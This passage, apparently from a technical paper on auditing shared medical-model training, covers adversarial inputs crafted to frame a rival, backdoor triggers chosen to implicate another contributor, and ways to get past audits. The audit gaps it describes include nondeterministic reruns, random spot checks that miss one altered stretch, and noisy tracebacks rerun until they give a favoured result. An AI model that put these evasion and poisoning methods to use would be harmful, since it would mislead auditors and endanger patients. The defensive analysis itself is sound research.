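A contributor who reports a fault chooses the input, and can choose one that points to a rival. Suppose contributor B wants to discredit F, which runs the pool's only children's hospital. B takes a child's scan and, using its own copy of the model, changes a few pixels at a time until the model gives a wrong diagnosis. The error is real, and it can be traced to F because the training data most similar to the scan are F's.

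The enclave can run the model itself, so B can't lie about the answer. To show that the fault occurred in ordinary use, the contributors could require a commitment to every prediction the model serves. For each query, the service would combine the input, the answer and the model's hash with a salt, hash the result, and add it to a log that all the contributors can read and nobody can rewrite. The user would keep the salt and a receipt. An inquiry would accept only reports that match an entry in the log.

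This would stop B from inventing an incident after a dispute begins, or from using a different version of the model. But B could submit the altered scan to the service before the dispute and get a genuine receipt. Receipts are therefore more convincing when several unrelated users encountered the same fault. Contributors get no receipts for predictions they make on their own copies of the model.

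Requiring a trigger that works on many public images would block B's single scan, but G could still frame someone through the poison itself. If G chose the coloured square that contributor C's scanner prints as the trigger, an honest report of the backdoor would lead to C's images as well as G's.

Retraining, which clears C, is the best protection in both cases. Without F's data, the model would have seen fewer children and would probably not do better on the altered scan. These conclusions follow from how the methods work, and they assume that contributors have the resources to retrain before accusing anyone.

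### Why a rerun may not match

G might ask the enclave to repeat the whole calculation. Even with the same code, data and random seeds, the result may differ, because computers round numbers after each operation and the order of the operations affects the rounding. In common 32-bit arithmetic,

(100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 = 1

100,000,000 + (−100,000,000 + 1) = 0

In the second line, the 1 disappears when the computer rounds the sum in brackets. A GPU adds thousands of numbers in parallel, in an order that can vary from run to run. The resulting differences are tiny at first but can grow over 10,000 training steps. Any difference changes the model's hash, so a mismatch after retraining isn't evidence of cheating. Guo and colleagues make the same point about repeating a training run, and they avoid the problem by recording the hashes during training.

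Some software can force operations to run in a fixed order, though this often slows the computation. *Training Witnesses* (2026), a system that sends evidence about each training step to a verifier, includes a faster version of the step with numerically identical results. But repeating the computation years later might also require the same type of GPU and the same software versions.

The spot checks of Karchmer and colleagues have this problem too. If exact repetition is impossible, they suggest comparing the two models' answers on test data, or their final losses, and allowing a small difference. That comparison could miss a backdoor unless the test data included the trigger, because a clean model and a backdoored one give almost the same answers to ordinary inputs.

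The enclave could also restart from one saved checkpoint and train only as far as the next, which leaves less time for differences to grow. Rizzini and colleagues describe a system that repeats randomly chosen stretches of a participant's training this way. Random checks are good at finding widespread cheating but can miss a single altered stretch. If one stretch in ten is altered, checking two finds it only 20% of the time. Karchmer and colleagues prove that a few false models can't distort their estimate much. Training lacks this protection, since 250 poisoned documents can be enough to plant a backdoor.

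Repeating the traceback is much easier, because it takes about a minute for the fine-tuned model. Rounding matters only if two contributors have almost equal scores or a score is very close to the threshold. The contributors could agree in advance to treat such results as inconclusive.

Random noise added for privacy is a bigger problem, because a record in VerifiableFL shows only that the code produced a certain output at least once. An operator could rerun a noisy traceback until a result cleared a friend, and release only that result. Averaging the results of many honest runs would also gradually remove the noise that protects patients. Both problems disappear if the enclave computes the noise from a sealed random seed and the hash of the report, so that the same report always gets the same noise.
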